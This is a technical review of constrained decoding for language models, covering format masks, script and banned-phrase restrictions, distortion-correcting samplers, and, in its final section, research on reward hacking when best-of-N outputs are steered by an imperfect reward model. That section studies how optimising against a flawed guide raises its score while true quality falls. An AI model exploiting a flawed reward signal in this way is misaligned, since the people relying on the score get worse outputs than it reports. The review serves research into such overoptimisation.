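Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether required formats harm reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), by a team at Appier, compared three levels of restriction: JSON mode, a prompt that asks for the format without enforcing it, and a free answer converted to the format afterward. For most models, the converted answers scored almost the same as free text. Stricter formats tended to hurt reasoning but could help with classification. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode on DDXPlus, a set of medical diagnosis questions. The paper suggests that JSON mode narrows the possible answers and so prevents mistakes in choosing among them.

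Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, called these "very serious accusations" and disputed that the evaluations showed structured output to be worse. The company .txt, which builds masking tools and has a direct interest in the answer, published the reply in November 2024. Its chief executive helps to maintain Outlines, a masking library that Louf (2024), in *Making model outputs dependable with structured generation*, presented to developers as a remedy for broken JSON. Reddy and colleagues also have an interest, because their own method looks better the worse plain masking performs.

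Nguyen and colleagues later ran controlled comparisons on eleven open models from four families. They concluded that the mask itself explains little of the apparent loss, and that most of it comes from unequal tests, in which the free and constrained runs use different prompts and ask for different kinds of output.

Reddy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by adding the prompt and the mask one at a time on MATH500:

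| Model size | Plain prompt | Prompt describes the JSON format | Same prompt, with mask | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Describing the format lowered accuracy by at most 5 points, and adding the mask lowered it by a further 9 to 28. However, the two unmasked columns include correct answers that aren't valid JSON. Elsewhere in the paper, Reddy and colleagues report results for the same models and problems when the prompt asked for JSON without a mask and only valid answers counted. The 14B model succeeded 47.0% of the time without the mask and 47.6% with it. At all six sizes, the two figures are within 3.4 points of each other.

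This largely reconciles the two sides. The mask prevented the models from solving problems in some other form, which they did much better than in JSON. It did not make them noticeably worse at solving problems in JSON itself. A deployer who needs JSON therefore gains nothing by removing the mask and asking for JSON in the prompt instead, but can gain a lot by letting the model work in free text first.

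The result also fits Nguyen and colleagues' proof that, with the prompt and any earlier reasoning fixed, masking cannot make a correct answer less likely if the mask permits it. The proof concerns probabilities under random sampling, so greedy decoding can still do worse under a mask. That might explain why the 14B model succeeded on GSM8K 91.1% of the time when asked for the format but 86.4% under the mask, though differences between the prompts might also explain the drop.

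### Room to reason

Errors under the mask can't all come from formats that demand the answer at once and leave no room to work it out, because the GSM8K and MATH500 formats both include a list of steps before the answer. In one MATH500 problem, a model had to express an infinite double sum in terms of two constants, p and q. It found the correct answer, p − q, in its free draft. Under the mask, it wrote eleven steps, brought in a term that doesn't belong, and answered q − p²/3.

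The room a format leaves for reasoning does seem to matter, though. Reddy and colleagues also used GSM-Symbolic, in which letters replace the numbers and the format allows only a formula, with no steps. Drafting first added 11 to 19 points there for the four largest models, compared with 2 to 11 on GSM8K. The two smallest models gained less than on GSM8K, perhaps because they could solve few of the symbolic problems even with a draft. The two sets also differ in difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive.

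The simplest way to give the model room to reason is to apply the mask late. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), the model reasons without restriction and the mask applies only to the final answer, so each line of reasoning has the same probability as it would without a mask.

Reddy and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. It solved 63.2% of MATH500 when it could answer freely, but 51.2% when it reasoned freely and a mask constrained its answer. When a second model of the same size converted its output into JSON, accuracy was 62.6%. A mask can therefore lower accuracy by 12 points even when it doesn't constrain the reasoning. However, the second model was an ordinary chat model, and it may have been better at writing JSON than a model trained mainly to reason. If so, separating the two steps matters less than choosing the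 right model for the second one.

### How well feasible mass predicts the loss

Reddy and colleagues attribute the damage to low feasible mass, which causes distortion that accumulates over a text. Across individual drafts, the cumulative logarithm of the feasible mass correlated at 0.71 with whether the final answer was correct. Tightening the format also lowered accuracy, as their explanation predicts. When the answer field on GSM8K had to be an integer instead of any text, the 1.5B model lost 3 points. The 3B model lost 10 or 19 points, depending on which of the paper's two conflicting baseline figures is right.

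They also write that larger gains in feasible mass coincide with larger gains in accuracy across models, but their figures for MATH500 don't bear this out:

| Model size | Feasible mass, mask only | Feasible mass, with draft | Gain in accuracy from drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.46 | 0.82 | 6 points |
| 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.78 | 20 points |
| 3B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 11 points |
| 7B | 0.80 | 0.92 | 11 points |
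| 8B | 0.71 | 0.88 | 6 points |
| 14B | 0.79 | 0.87 | 11 points |

The two models whose feasible mass rose most gained the least accuracy. The 7B model had the highest feasible mass under plain masking, yet it lost the most points from the mask. The proportional losses are closer to what the theory predicts, because the 1B model lost 71% of its correct answers and the 7B model lost 39%. Six models are too few to settle how feasible mass relates to accuracy. The link may be weak partly because averaging over all tokens gives a surprising quotation mark the same weight as a surprising number, although only the number can be wrong.

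Masking can also help a lot when feasible mass is low. In FOLIO, the models had to translate logic puzzles into a strict notation that a theorem prover could check. They strongly resisted this notation, and none succeeded more than 1% of the time when the prompt only asked for it. With the mask, they succeeded 15% to 23% of the time. Drafting first raised this by up to 12 points for the 7B model.

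At the other extreme, the model may rarely choose a token that the mask forbids. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) observe in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* that modern models write correct code most of the time without a constraint. Their program therefore draws a token from the unaltered model, checks it, and draws again only if it breaks a rule. When the first token is acceptable, the step is identical to ordinary generation. This made the program more than three times as fast as two alternatives that compute the full set of permitted tokens in advance.

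### Reasoning in one language

Some masks restrict the reasoning itself. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) studied QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese reasoning model. The model mixed Chinese and English in 77% of its answers to Chinese versions of the MATH500 problems, switching about seven times per problem, but in only 0.6% of its answers to English prompts.

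The researchers masked all English tokens outside mathematical expressions to force the model to reason in Chinese. With Chinese prompts, the mask lowered the model's accuracy by 5.6 points, from 91%. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the mask had no effect.

English made up only about 4% of the tokens in the unrestricted answers, so the mask probably changed very little at most steps. A constraint can therefore have a high average feasible mass and still do harm, because the few words it blocks can be important. In one answer, the model used the English word "undefined" for a division by zero. That word is a single token with a clear meaning, whereas the Chinese alternatives take two tokens each and can also mean "meaningless" or "not yet defined".

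The same mask improved accuracy on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. Without a mask, the model solved 88% of the questions in Chinese and 84% in English translation. Li and colleagues think the model learned this kind of problem mainly from Chinese texts, and that its tendency to switch to English lowers its accuracy here.

To find out which switches mattered, they blocked natural ones or forced artificial ones, one position at a time, and let the model finish. On Gaokao Cloze, about 76% of the switches made no difference to whether the answer was correct, 14% helped and 10% hurt. The researchers then trained a small network to distinguish these cases using the model's internal state, and used it to decide when to apply the mask. Compared with unrestricted reasoning, this selective mask raised accuracy by 1.6 points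 on MATH500 and 2.9 on Gaokao Cloze. The gains varied considerably between runs, and Gaokao Cloze has so few questions that 2.9 points amounts to very few answers.

Restricting the writing system has much larger effects. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, gave logic puzzles in six languages to three reasoning models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. In each puzzle, every character either always lies or always tells the truth, and the model has to work out who does which. The mask allowed only the chosen script during the reasoning and left the final answer free. The table shows average accuracy:

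| Language of the puzzle | No mask | Its own script only | Latin script only | Chinese characters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% |
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% |

For Hindi, Arabic and Japanese, the models were far more accurate when a mask forced them to reason in Latin script, presumably mostly in English, than when they were unconstrained. Wang and colleagues also examined the models' intermediate layers. On a Hindi puzzle, almost all the layers of the 70B model favoured Latin-script tokens, and Hindi script appeared only in the last few. The prompt apparently leads the model to write its reasoning in Hindi, although it works better in English, and a mask that blocks Hindi prevents this.

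Requiring the models to reason in Chinese characters barely reduced their accuracy on Chinese puzzles, unlike on the MATH500 problems. The studies used different models, and puzzles about liars need few of the technical terms that QwQ tends to write in English.

Neither study measured feasible mass, but the results suggest that it matters less than the model's ability in the permitted language. Models almost never reason in Chinese about an English puzzle, and forcing them to lowered accuracy by 26 points. Forcing the Latin script on a Hindi puzzle also overrides much of what the model would have written, but it raised accuracy by 24 points. Some of the results behind these averages are erratic. When the mask allowed both Arabic and Chinese characters, accuracy on Arabic puzzles rose from 35% to 81% for the 32B model but fell from 34% to 31% for the 70B model.

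### Banned words and phrases

Language models overuse certain words and phrases. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the name "Elara" appears about 85,000 times as often in stories by Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, as in human writing. Such words and phrases are a natural target for a ban because the model is especially likely to write them.

The usual way to ban a word is to give its token a bias of −100, but most words and all phrases consist of several tokens. If the tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token also bans every other word that begins with it, including "cat" itself. The ban applies in every context, so the model cannot write "cat" even when it is describing a pet.

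Paech and colleagues' sampler waits until a complete banned phrase has appeared. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability at that position only, and draws again:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

where s is a strength between 0 and 1. At full strength the token becomes ten billion times less likely, which amounts to a hard ban. Because the sampler checks the finished wording, it can also enforce bans that have no fixed first token. A model that often wrote sentences of the form "it's not X, it's Y" stopped doing so entirely when the ban described the pattern as a whole.

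At lower strengths, the sampler allows a banned word if the model has no good alternative. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" is on the ban list, and the strength is 0.2. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next best token, "Mural", 0.0005. The penalty divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, to 0.0099. To keep the text coherent, the sampler also discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the leading one. "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely as "Tapestry", so only "Tapestry" remains. The sampler accepts it and ignores that occurrence from then on, because otherwise it would return to the same place forever.

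A strength just above 0.23 would make "Mural" a candidate again. The strength therefore sets how strongly the model must favor a banned phrase before the ban allows it. In tests, a setting of 0.4 removed about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt explicitly demanded them. Deployers usually want this for style, but it would be a poor rule for a word that must never appear, because the ban fails when the model favors the word most strongly.

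Longer ban lists damaged the writing under token bans but not under the backtracking sampler. Paech and colleagues had Gemma-3-12B write 1,000 stories for each method and list size, and GPT-5 scored the writing out of 100. The average was 67.8 without any ban. Token bans made the output unusable with 2,000 banned patterns, and with 8,000 the score fell to 28. The stories became repetitive, misspelt and incoherent. The backtracking sampler removed all 8,000 patterns and scored slightly above the original model. No human raters checked these scores.

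Both methods banned the same phrases, so the model's preference for those phrases can't explain the difference. A story about Freya is as easy to write as one about Elara, and once the sampler has gone back to the start of the name, it has plenty of good alternatives. Token bans do badly because they remove thousands of common word beginnings at every step, which lowers the feasible mass even in sentences that would never have contained a banned phrase.

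However, backtracking cut the number of tokens generated per second by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues regard these as worst cases, partly because their program checks text only after generating each chunk.

A deployer who can change the weights can avoid this delay. Each time the sampler goes back, it records the token it rejected and the acceptable alternatives, and these records can serve as training data. Paech and colleagues compared their own training method, FTPO, with DPO, a standard way of training on preferences:

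| Patterns banned | Removed by FTPO | Writing score | Removed by DPO | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 82% | 63.0 |
| 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 81% | 58.2 |
| 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 81% | 54.6 |

FTPO preserved writing quality by adjusting the scores of the targeted tokens and keeping the other tokens close to their original scores. But on the longest list, it left 17% of the banned patterns in place, while the sampler left none. With DPO, the writing got worse as the list grew, and the vocabulary became about a quarter less varied.

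## Experiments on samplers that correct the distortion

A hard mask makes outputs valid but can distort their proportions, while rejection sampling keeps the proportions but needs 1/p drafts on average. Several research groups have looked for a sampler that stays close to the model's proportions with fewer drafts.

### Training a better source of drafts

Kim and colleagues kept rejection sampling but changed the source of the drafts. No left-to-right model can match exact conditioning in general, so their method, GUARD, trains a copy of the model to come close and then discards any of its drafts that fail the check. They tested whether GUARD could get Gemma-2B to include the word "amazing" in 30 tokens (p = 0.0023) and get a version of GPT-2 trained on short everyday stories to write happy endings after gloomy openings (p = 0.005). The story test used five openings, and an ending passed if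 a classifier gave its last sentence a probability of joy above 0.98.

Ordinary fine-tuning on valid drafts wastes most of the work. Of 800,000 drafts from Gemma, only about 1,840 contain "amazing". GUARD instead draws its training texts from the copy as it improves:

1. The copy writes a batch of drafts, and the program keeps the valid ones.
2. The program weights each valid draft by the original model's probability of it, divided by the copy's.
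3. Training raises the copy's probability of each valid draft in proportion to its weight.

As the copy improves, more of its drafts are valid, which gives it more training data. The weights also keep it from settling on a few easy texts, because texts it writes too often get low weights. To shorten the slow start, Kim and colleagues prompted the original model to use "amazing" or write a happy ending, collected 10,000 drafts, and first trained the copy on the valid ones.

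The acceptance rate for "amazing" rose almost 180-fold, to about 41%, so a valid text took 2.4 drafts on average instead of 435. For the stories, with 1.5 million training drafts, the rate rose about 60-fold, to 30%.

Prompting alone also raised the acceptance rate without training, but the valid texts were much more alike. The table shows Self-BLEU, a score based on the word sequences that texts in a sample share, so higher scores mean less variety.

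| Source of the valid texts | Overlap, "amazing" | Overlap, stories |
|---|---|---|
| Exact conditioning | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| GUARD | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Prompting, then rejection | 0.16 | 0.55 |

Prompting also moved "amazing" towards the start of the text, whereas exact conditioning and GUARD spread it fairly evenly. The prompted stories turned cheerful early and abruptly. In one, an uncle falls ill and can't afford health care, and the story ends with "Best of luck! Ever!" In a GUARD story with the same opening, his aunt buys him medicine and he recovers. Both models were small and not tuned to follow instructions. A current chat model would probably handle the prompt more naturally, but its texts might not be as varied as under exact conditioning.

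GUARD isn't purely a decoding method, because it requires training the copy. Counting only drafts, the savings match what training used after about 1,850 texts for "amazing" and about 7,600 for the stories. Each new constraint requires a new copy, so GUARD may suit a company that enforces one rule on millions of outputs, but not a user who changes the rule with every request.

### Learning from earlier texts

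A sampler can also correct the distortion without changing the weights, by using what it records from earlier texts. ASAp, a method from Park and colleagues, starts with an ordinary mask, which treats every permitted token as if a valid ending were certain to follow. As it writes, it records how much probability the mask removes at each step. It then works backwards through the finished text, lowers its estimate of the chance of a valid ending after each opening, and uses the new estimates in the look-ahead rule for the next text.

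In Park and colleagues' example with binary strings, a single forced 00000 lowers ASAp's estimate of the chance of a valid ending after 0 from 1 to less than a billionth. The next string will then almost certainly start with 1. But ASAp still outputs the first, distorted string, so it doesn't help a user who wants only one string.

Samplers can go wrong in many more ways on real grammars. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B for each of 36 problems, most of which asked for a short program in a restricted language. On one problem, 1,588 of ASAp's samples were correct, compared with 12 under the mask. On another, ASAp produced only 69 correct samples, compared with 363 under the mask, because the mask's bias happened to favour the most likely output. For some problems, ASAp's distribution had barely improved after 2,000 samples.

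### Going back within a text

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) uses the same estimates to revise a text while the model is still writing it. In the paper's example, a programmer needs the rank of a matrix in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model gives the function name `matrix_rank` a probability of 57%, but version 2.0 no longer has that function. Its second choice, `linalg.matrix_rank`, has 19% and is correct. A mask permits the first token, "matrix", because other valid names begin with it. Once the model has written "matrix", the mask blocks "rank", and the most likely result is `matrix_power`, a different function that originally had a probability of 0.2%.

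At that point, AdapTrack detects that the mask has removed 99.6% of the probability after "matrix_". It recalculates the probability of the first token, "matrix", now that `matrix_rank` is impossible, and gets 0.55% instead of 60%. It therefore keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.55/60, or about 0.9%, and otherwise replaces it with another first token. If the mask had removed only a little probability, AdapTrack would nearly always have kept "matrix".

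To test this on many functions, Li and colleagues collected 419 from the first version of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. The second version keeps them under longer names. The code given to the models did not indicate which version was in use, but the program that checked the names had this information. The table shows how often the first attempt was exactly right when only the longer names were valid.

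| Model | No constraint | Mask | AdapTrack | Extra model calls, compared with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7% | 18% | 55% | 58% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 6% | 11% | 51% | 58% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 2% | 10% | 45% | 57% |
| CodeLlama Python 7B | 12% | 21% | 61% | 47% |

These models assigned much higher probability to the old names, though they had often learned the new ones. The mask blocked invalid names but did not let the models go back to the point where the valid name begins. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, the gain over masking was smaller, at 11 to 14 points. On two general programming benchmarks, where the check covered data types, it was between 0.6 and 5 points. In the tests on function names, going back at most eight tokens gave nearly all the benefit.

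Li and colleagues also repeated Park and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B. The table shows the KL divergence from the model's distribution. The values in each column include the same unknown constant, so only differences within a column are meaningful.

| Method | String programs | Loop conditions | Sentence parsing | Binary strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 11.4 | 7.1 | 19.9 | 23.1 |
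| ASAp | 12.1 | 7.8 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| AdapTrack | 9.3 | 7.0 | 16.9 | 19.5 |

ASAp clearly beat the mask only on the binary strings, the example that Park and colleagues designed to expose the problem. AdapTrack was closest in every column, but only barely for the loop conditions. Its proof guarantees the right proportions only among the texts that the program has explored. For any other opening, the program still treats a valid ending as certain.

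### Writing without a given letter

Banning a vowel makes errors possible at almost every word. If 5% of tokens contained the letter, only about one 200-token draft in 28,000 would avoid it. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) calls such constraints dense and proposes AprAD, a method that backtracks only as far as necessary.

When AprAD meets an error, it removes the probability of that exact text from its record of the model's distribution. It then goes through the text from the beginning and keeps each token with a probability equal to the token's new probability divided by its old one, or always if the new one is higher. At the first token it rejects, it draws a replacement and continues from there. Removing one text changes the early tokens' probabilities very little, so most of the text usually survives. AprAD deletes tokens only after an error,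 whereas VGB, the backtracking algorithm of Rohatgi and colleagues, deletes them throughout generation. Waiting for an error saves time, but it prevents AprAD from reproducing the exact distribution.

Melcer and colleagues gave Mistral-7B five tasks, such as describing elephants or criticising the Mona Lisa, and banned each of the five vowels in turn. They stopped each text at 200 tokens or 2,000 model calls. Four AI researchers, who didn't know which method had produced each text, rated its quality and whether it followed the spirit of the rule.

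| Method | Quality (1–5) | Spirit of the rule (1–3) | Model calls per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.7 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Mask | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1 |
| AprAD | 4.5 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| ASAp with restarts | 1.7 | 2.4 | 321 |

The masked model often began a word that needed the banned letter and then had to finish it some other way. When the letter A was banned, its history of artificial intelligence contained "computionl modeles" and Cyrillic characters that look like A. AprAD could go back to a point before the word and choose a different word. Its history of the same subject begins with "intelligent technology".

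The version of ASAp in this test restarts from the first token after every error, which makes it exact but very slow. It usually reached the limit of 2,000 calls after a few words, which mostly explains its low quality score. The study is small, with 25 texts per method and one rater per text, but the gap between AprAD and the mask is large, and the examples show why.

Melcer and colleagues ran a simulation in which the model generated three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. They varied which of the 27 possible texts were valid. ASAp with restarts matched exact conditioning in every case, apart from sampling noise.

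| Valid texts | p | KL from exact: mask | KL from exact: AprAD | Calls per letter: mask | Calls per letter: AprAD | Calls per letter: ASAp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 19 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 5.7 |

The samplers need more computation as p falls, and the increase is steepest for ASAp. The distortion follows a different pattern and is worst with 19 valid texts, where only AAC starts with A. Masking produces AAC 1/3 of the time instead of 1/19. With only two valid texts, AAA and BAA, there is no distortion because A and B are equally likely to lead to a valid ending.

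The choice of method hardly matters when a model rarely breaks the rule. Melcer and colleagues had StarCoder2 write Python programs without calling functions that don't exist. With no constraint, 95% of the larger StarCoder2 model's programs ran without an undefined-name error. Across the whole benchmark, 30.6% of its programs passed their tests without a constraint, 30.8% with the mask, and 31.6% with either AprAD or ASAp.

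### Improving a valid text step by step

Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, start from a complete masked text and improve on it. Their program generates a second text under the same mask, either from scratch or from some point in the first, and decides at random whether to switch. It repeats this a set number of times and releases the last text. This is a Markov chain, a process in which each step depends only on the current state. If the program always starts from scratch, the rule is

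chance of switching = product of feasible masses along the new text / product along the old text

or 1 if that is larger. Masking inflates a text's probability by dividing it by exactly this product, so the rule favours texts that the mask inflated least. Every text in the chain is valid, and the distribution approaches exact conditioning as the number of steps grows.

How quickly the chain converges depends on the mask. In the earlier trap, the mask begins with token A 90% of the time, although only 1% of the texts should. The chain always accepts a B text when it is at an A text, but the mask proposes a B text only once in ten steps on average. After ten steps, 32% of the outputs would still begin with A. Rejection sampling is exact in that example and needs only 11 drafts on average, so the chain is worth using only when p is much smaller.

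In one test, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model asked for a test script for the database program SQLite produced 2 valid scripts in 500 unconstrained drafts. Ten steps of the chain brought the distribution closer to the target than masking did, while 100 samples from ASAp were further from it than masked samples. On Park and colleagues' problems, ten steps from scratch lowered the measured KL divergence about fivefold compared with masking. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues' formula for this measure includes an unknown constant, so the outputs were not necessarily five times closer to the target.

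The scripts served as starting inputs for fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running a program on many altered inputs. After an hour, fuzzing from masked scripts had reached 28.3% of the branches in SQLite's code, compared with 29.9% for ASAp and 33.7% for the best version of the chain. Closeness to the model's distribution doesn't fully explain this ranking. ASAp did better than masking although its distribution was further from the target, and the version of the chain closest to the target reached the fewest branches of any version. So a deployer who wants variety may not want exact conditioning.

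Kim and colleagues had less success with a chain. They started with a GUARD copy that was still some way from the target and compared only the position of "amazing" in the text. Halving the distance took ten times the computation, and cutting it to a tenth took 50 times. An alternative that also rejects valid drafts the copy produces too often halved the distance with 1.36 times the computation, but still needed almost ten times to cut it to a tenth.

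### Weighted texts in parallel

Sequential Monte Carlo generates many texts in parallel. At each step, it extends every text with a token drawn from a proposal distribution, such as the masked model. It then weights each text by the model's probability of the new token divided by the proposal's. For a masked model, this ratio is the feasible mass, the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. Finally, it resamples the texts in proportion to their weights, so texts whose allowed tokens were unlikely tend to be dropped and the others duplicated.

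With 16 texts in the trap, about 14 would start with A. After the second token, each of these has a weight of 0.001 and each text that starts with B has a weight of 0.9, so the B texts hold almost all the weight. But there is at least an 18% chance that no text starts with B, and then there are only A texts to reweight. The method approaches exact conditioning as the number of texts grows, and the number it needs depends on the proposal.

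Dang and colleagues therefore improve the proposal. They combine their mask, which respects the token limit, with a hidden Markov model's estimate of the chance of a valid ending. With a good estimate, nearly all the texts in the trap would start with B. In tests on function calls, sentences with required keywords and database queries, their proposals needed significantly fewer parallel texts than an ordinary mask. The hidden Markov model must be trained to imitate the language model, but this training doesn't depend on the constraint. A deployer can therefore reuse it for any rule that a finite automaton can check, whereas GUARD's copy works for only one rule.

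### As the constraint gets rarer

Unlike rejection sampling, none of these methods requires an amount of compute that depends on p alone. The studies used different models and tasks, so the compute figures in the table are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Cost in the tests | What makes a rarer constraint harder |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD | About a million training drafts, then 2 or 3 per text | Too few valid drafts to start training |
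| ASAp | One draft per text, but up to thousands of texts before it improves | More distinct ways to fail |
| AdapTrack | About 1.5 times the calls of a mask | Errors that appear late |
| AprAD | 1.02 calls per token for code, 4.2 for banned letters | Errors that appear late or at almost every token |
| Markov chain | Up to 10 extra drafts per text | A mask that rarely proposes the right kind of text |
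| Weighted parallel texts | One draft per parallel text | A proposal that rarely starts the right kind of text |

Of these methods, GUARD fails most abruptly when early successes are rare, because its training needs valid drafts to begin. If only one in a million drafts from the original model were valid, 800,000 drafts would contain 0.8 valid texts on average, and often none. Training could then begin only if a prompt made valid drafts much more common.

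For the backtracking methods, the kind of constraint matters more than its rarity. A banned letter is detectable as soon as the model writes it, so AprAD can repair the text with little computation even when almost no free draft would pass. A gloomy story fails only at its last sentence. Removing that one story from the record barely changes the probabilities of its earlier sentences, so AprAD would mostly rewrite the final words until the story passed the classifier, leaving a cheerful ending on an otherwise gloomy story. Of the methods in the table, only GUARD has been tested on a constraint of that kind.

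## Experiments on exploiting the guiding classifier

The samplers in the previous section mostly enforced rules that a program can check without error. Qualities such as helpfulness and safety require a trained guide, and steering towards its highest scores favours both good outputs and outputs that it overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking, or overoptimisation, when the guide's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

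### The winner's curse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the winner's curse to best-of-N. In an auction, the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, the winning draft in best-of-N usually wins partly because it is good and partly because the guide overrates it.

Suppose a draft's true quality and the guide's error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The guide's score is the sum of the two. The winning draft then looks like this on average:

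| Drafts | Guide's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The overestimate grows with every row, but quality also rises, so a longer search still helps. Quality starts to fall only if the guide's errors are concentrated among the highest scores, as in the earlier example, where one output in 10,000 was invalid but outscored every valid one.

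A resisted constraint makes the problem worse because it requires stronger steering. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If steering multiplies each reply's probability by exp(score) and then renormalizes, using these values as scores raises the neutral reply's probability to only 23%. Exaggerating the scores to 0 and 3 raises it to 69%.

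If the neutral reply had a probability of 0.001, the guide's scores for the two replies would have to differ by 6.9 to make them equally likely. A deployer could multiply all the guide's scores by 6.9, but this would also amplify its mistakes.

The guiding classifier is also likely to make more mistakes when the model resists the constraint. If it was trained on the model's ordinary outputs, very few of its training examples satisfy the constraint, so the search leads to the kind of outputs that its training data covers least.

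### How far a guide can be trusted

Measuring reward hacking requires the true quality of a great many outputs, which is expensive if people have to judge them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained other reward models on its preferences, used those as guides, and checked the results against the gold model. For best-of-N, the gold score followed a simple curve:

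gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the unsteered model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain rises at first, peaks at d = α / 2β and then falls. The guide's own score kept rising. With the language model and the amount of training data held fixed, α and β changed smoothly with the size of the guide, so the researchers could predict where the peak would be.

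They found no equally clear rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

largest possible gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons between answers in the guide's training data and K is the KL divergence that the deployer allows. The limit on M comes from a counting argument. In their model, M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M normally distributed answers is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average.

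In their experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences used to train guides of three sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each guide chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. As the amount of preference data, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score closely followed the predicted √log M curve for all three sizes. For the smallest guide, a curve based on log M fitted almost as well, so the square root is less certain than the general finding that extra data brings slowly diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40%.

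The rule also gives a rough estimate of how much data is needed to enforce a constraint the model resists. If the model satisfies the constraint with probability p on its own, enforcing it requires a KL divergence of at least log(1/p). For log M to be at least this large, the guide needs at least about 1/p relevant comparisons, which is a thousand at p = 0.001 and a million at p = 0.000001. The estimate is rough because the theory assumes normally distributed quality instead of a yes-or-no constraint.

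### Whether quality peaks only once

Khalaf and colleagues ask what shapes the curve of true quality can take as the number of drafts grows. They rank all possible outputs by the guide's score and describe each by its percentile, u, from 0 to 1. Best-of-N then picks an output at percentile u with density N × u^(N−1), which concentrates near 1 as N grows. The average true quality is

∫ quality(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

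In one of their examples, quality is proportional to u¹² × (1 − u), which is highest at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. On a scale where the best possible output has a quality of 1, the average works out as follows:

| Drafts | Average percentile | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

Their theorem states that true quality changes direction at most once. It can therefore keep improving, keep declining, rise and then fall (reward hacking), or fall and then rise, which they call reward grokking.

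The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose quality is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the guide's score and in the top 0.01%, and 0 everywhere else. Average quality is then 0.40 with one draft, 0.60 with three, 0.01 with 50 and almost 1 with 100,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion does hold if quality rises with the guide's score up to some point and falls beyond it. This is plausible for many guides, but a deployer can't assume it.

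Khalaf and colleagues then looked for the patterns in practice. They took 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts from a dataset that other researchers had generated with a fine-tuned version of Pythia, a small open-weight model with 1.4 billion parameters. They used a reward model trained on human preferences as the ground truth. The guides were far smaller, with 44 million parameters, and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference labels from this reward model. In half of the training sets, the researchers added 25% label noise to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

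Reward hacking occurred even with clean labels, but it was more severe with noisy labels and with less training data. Some guides made the answers worse from the second draft onwards, so it was best not to use them. With others, quality stayed flat or fell over a long range and then rose suddenly. The guides were unusually weak, so the experiment shows that all these patterns can occur, but not how often they do with the much larger reward models that deployers use now.

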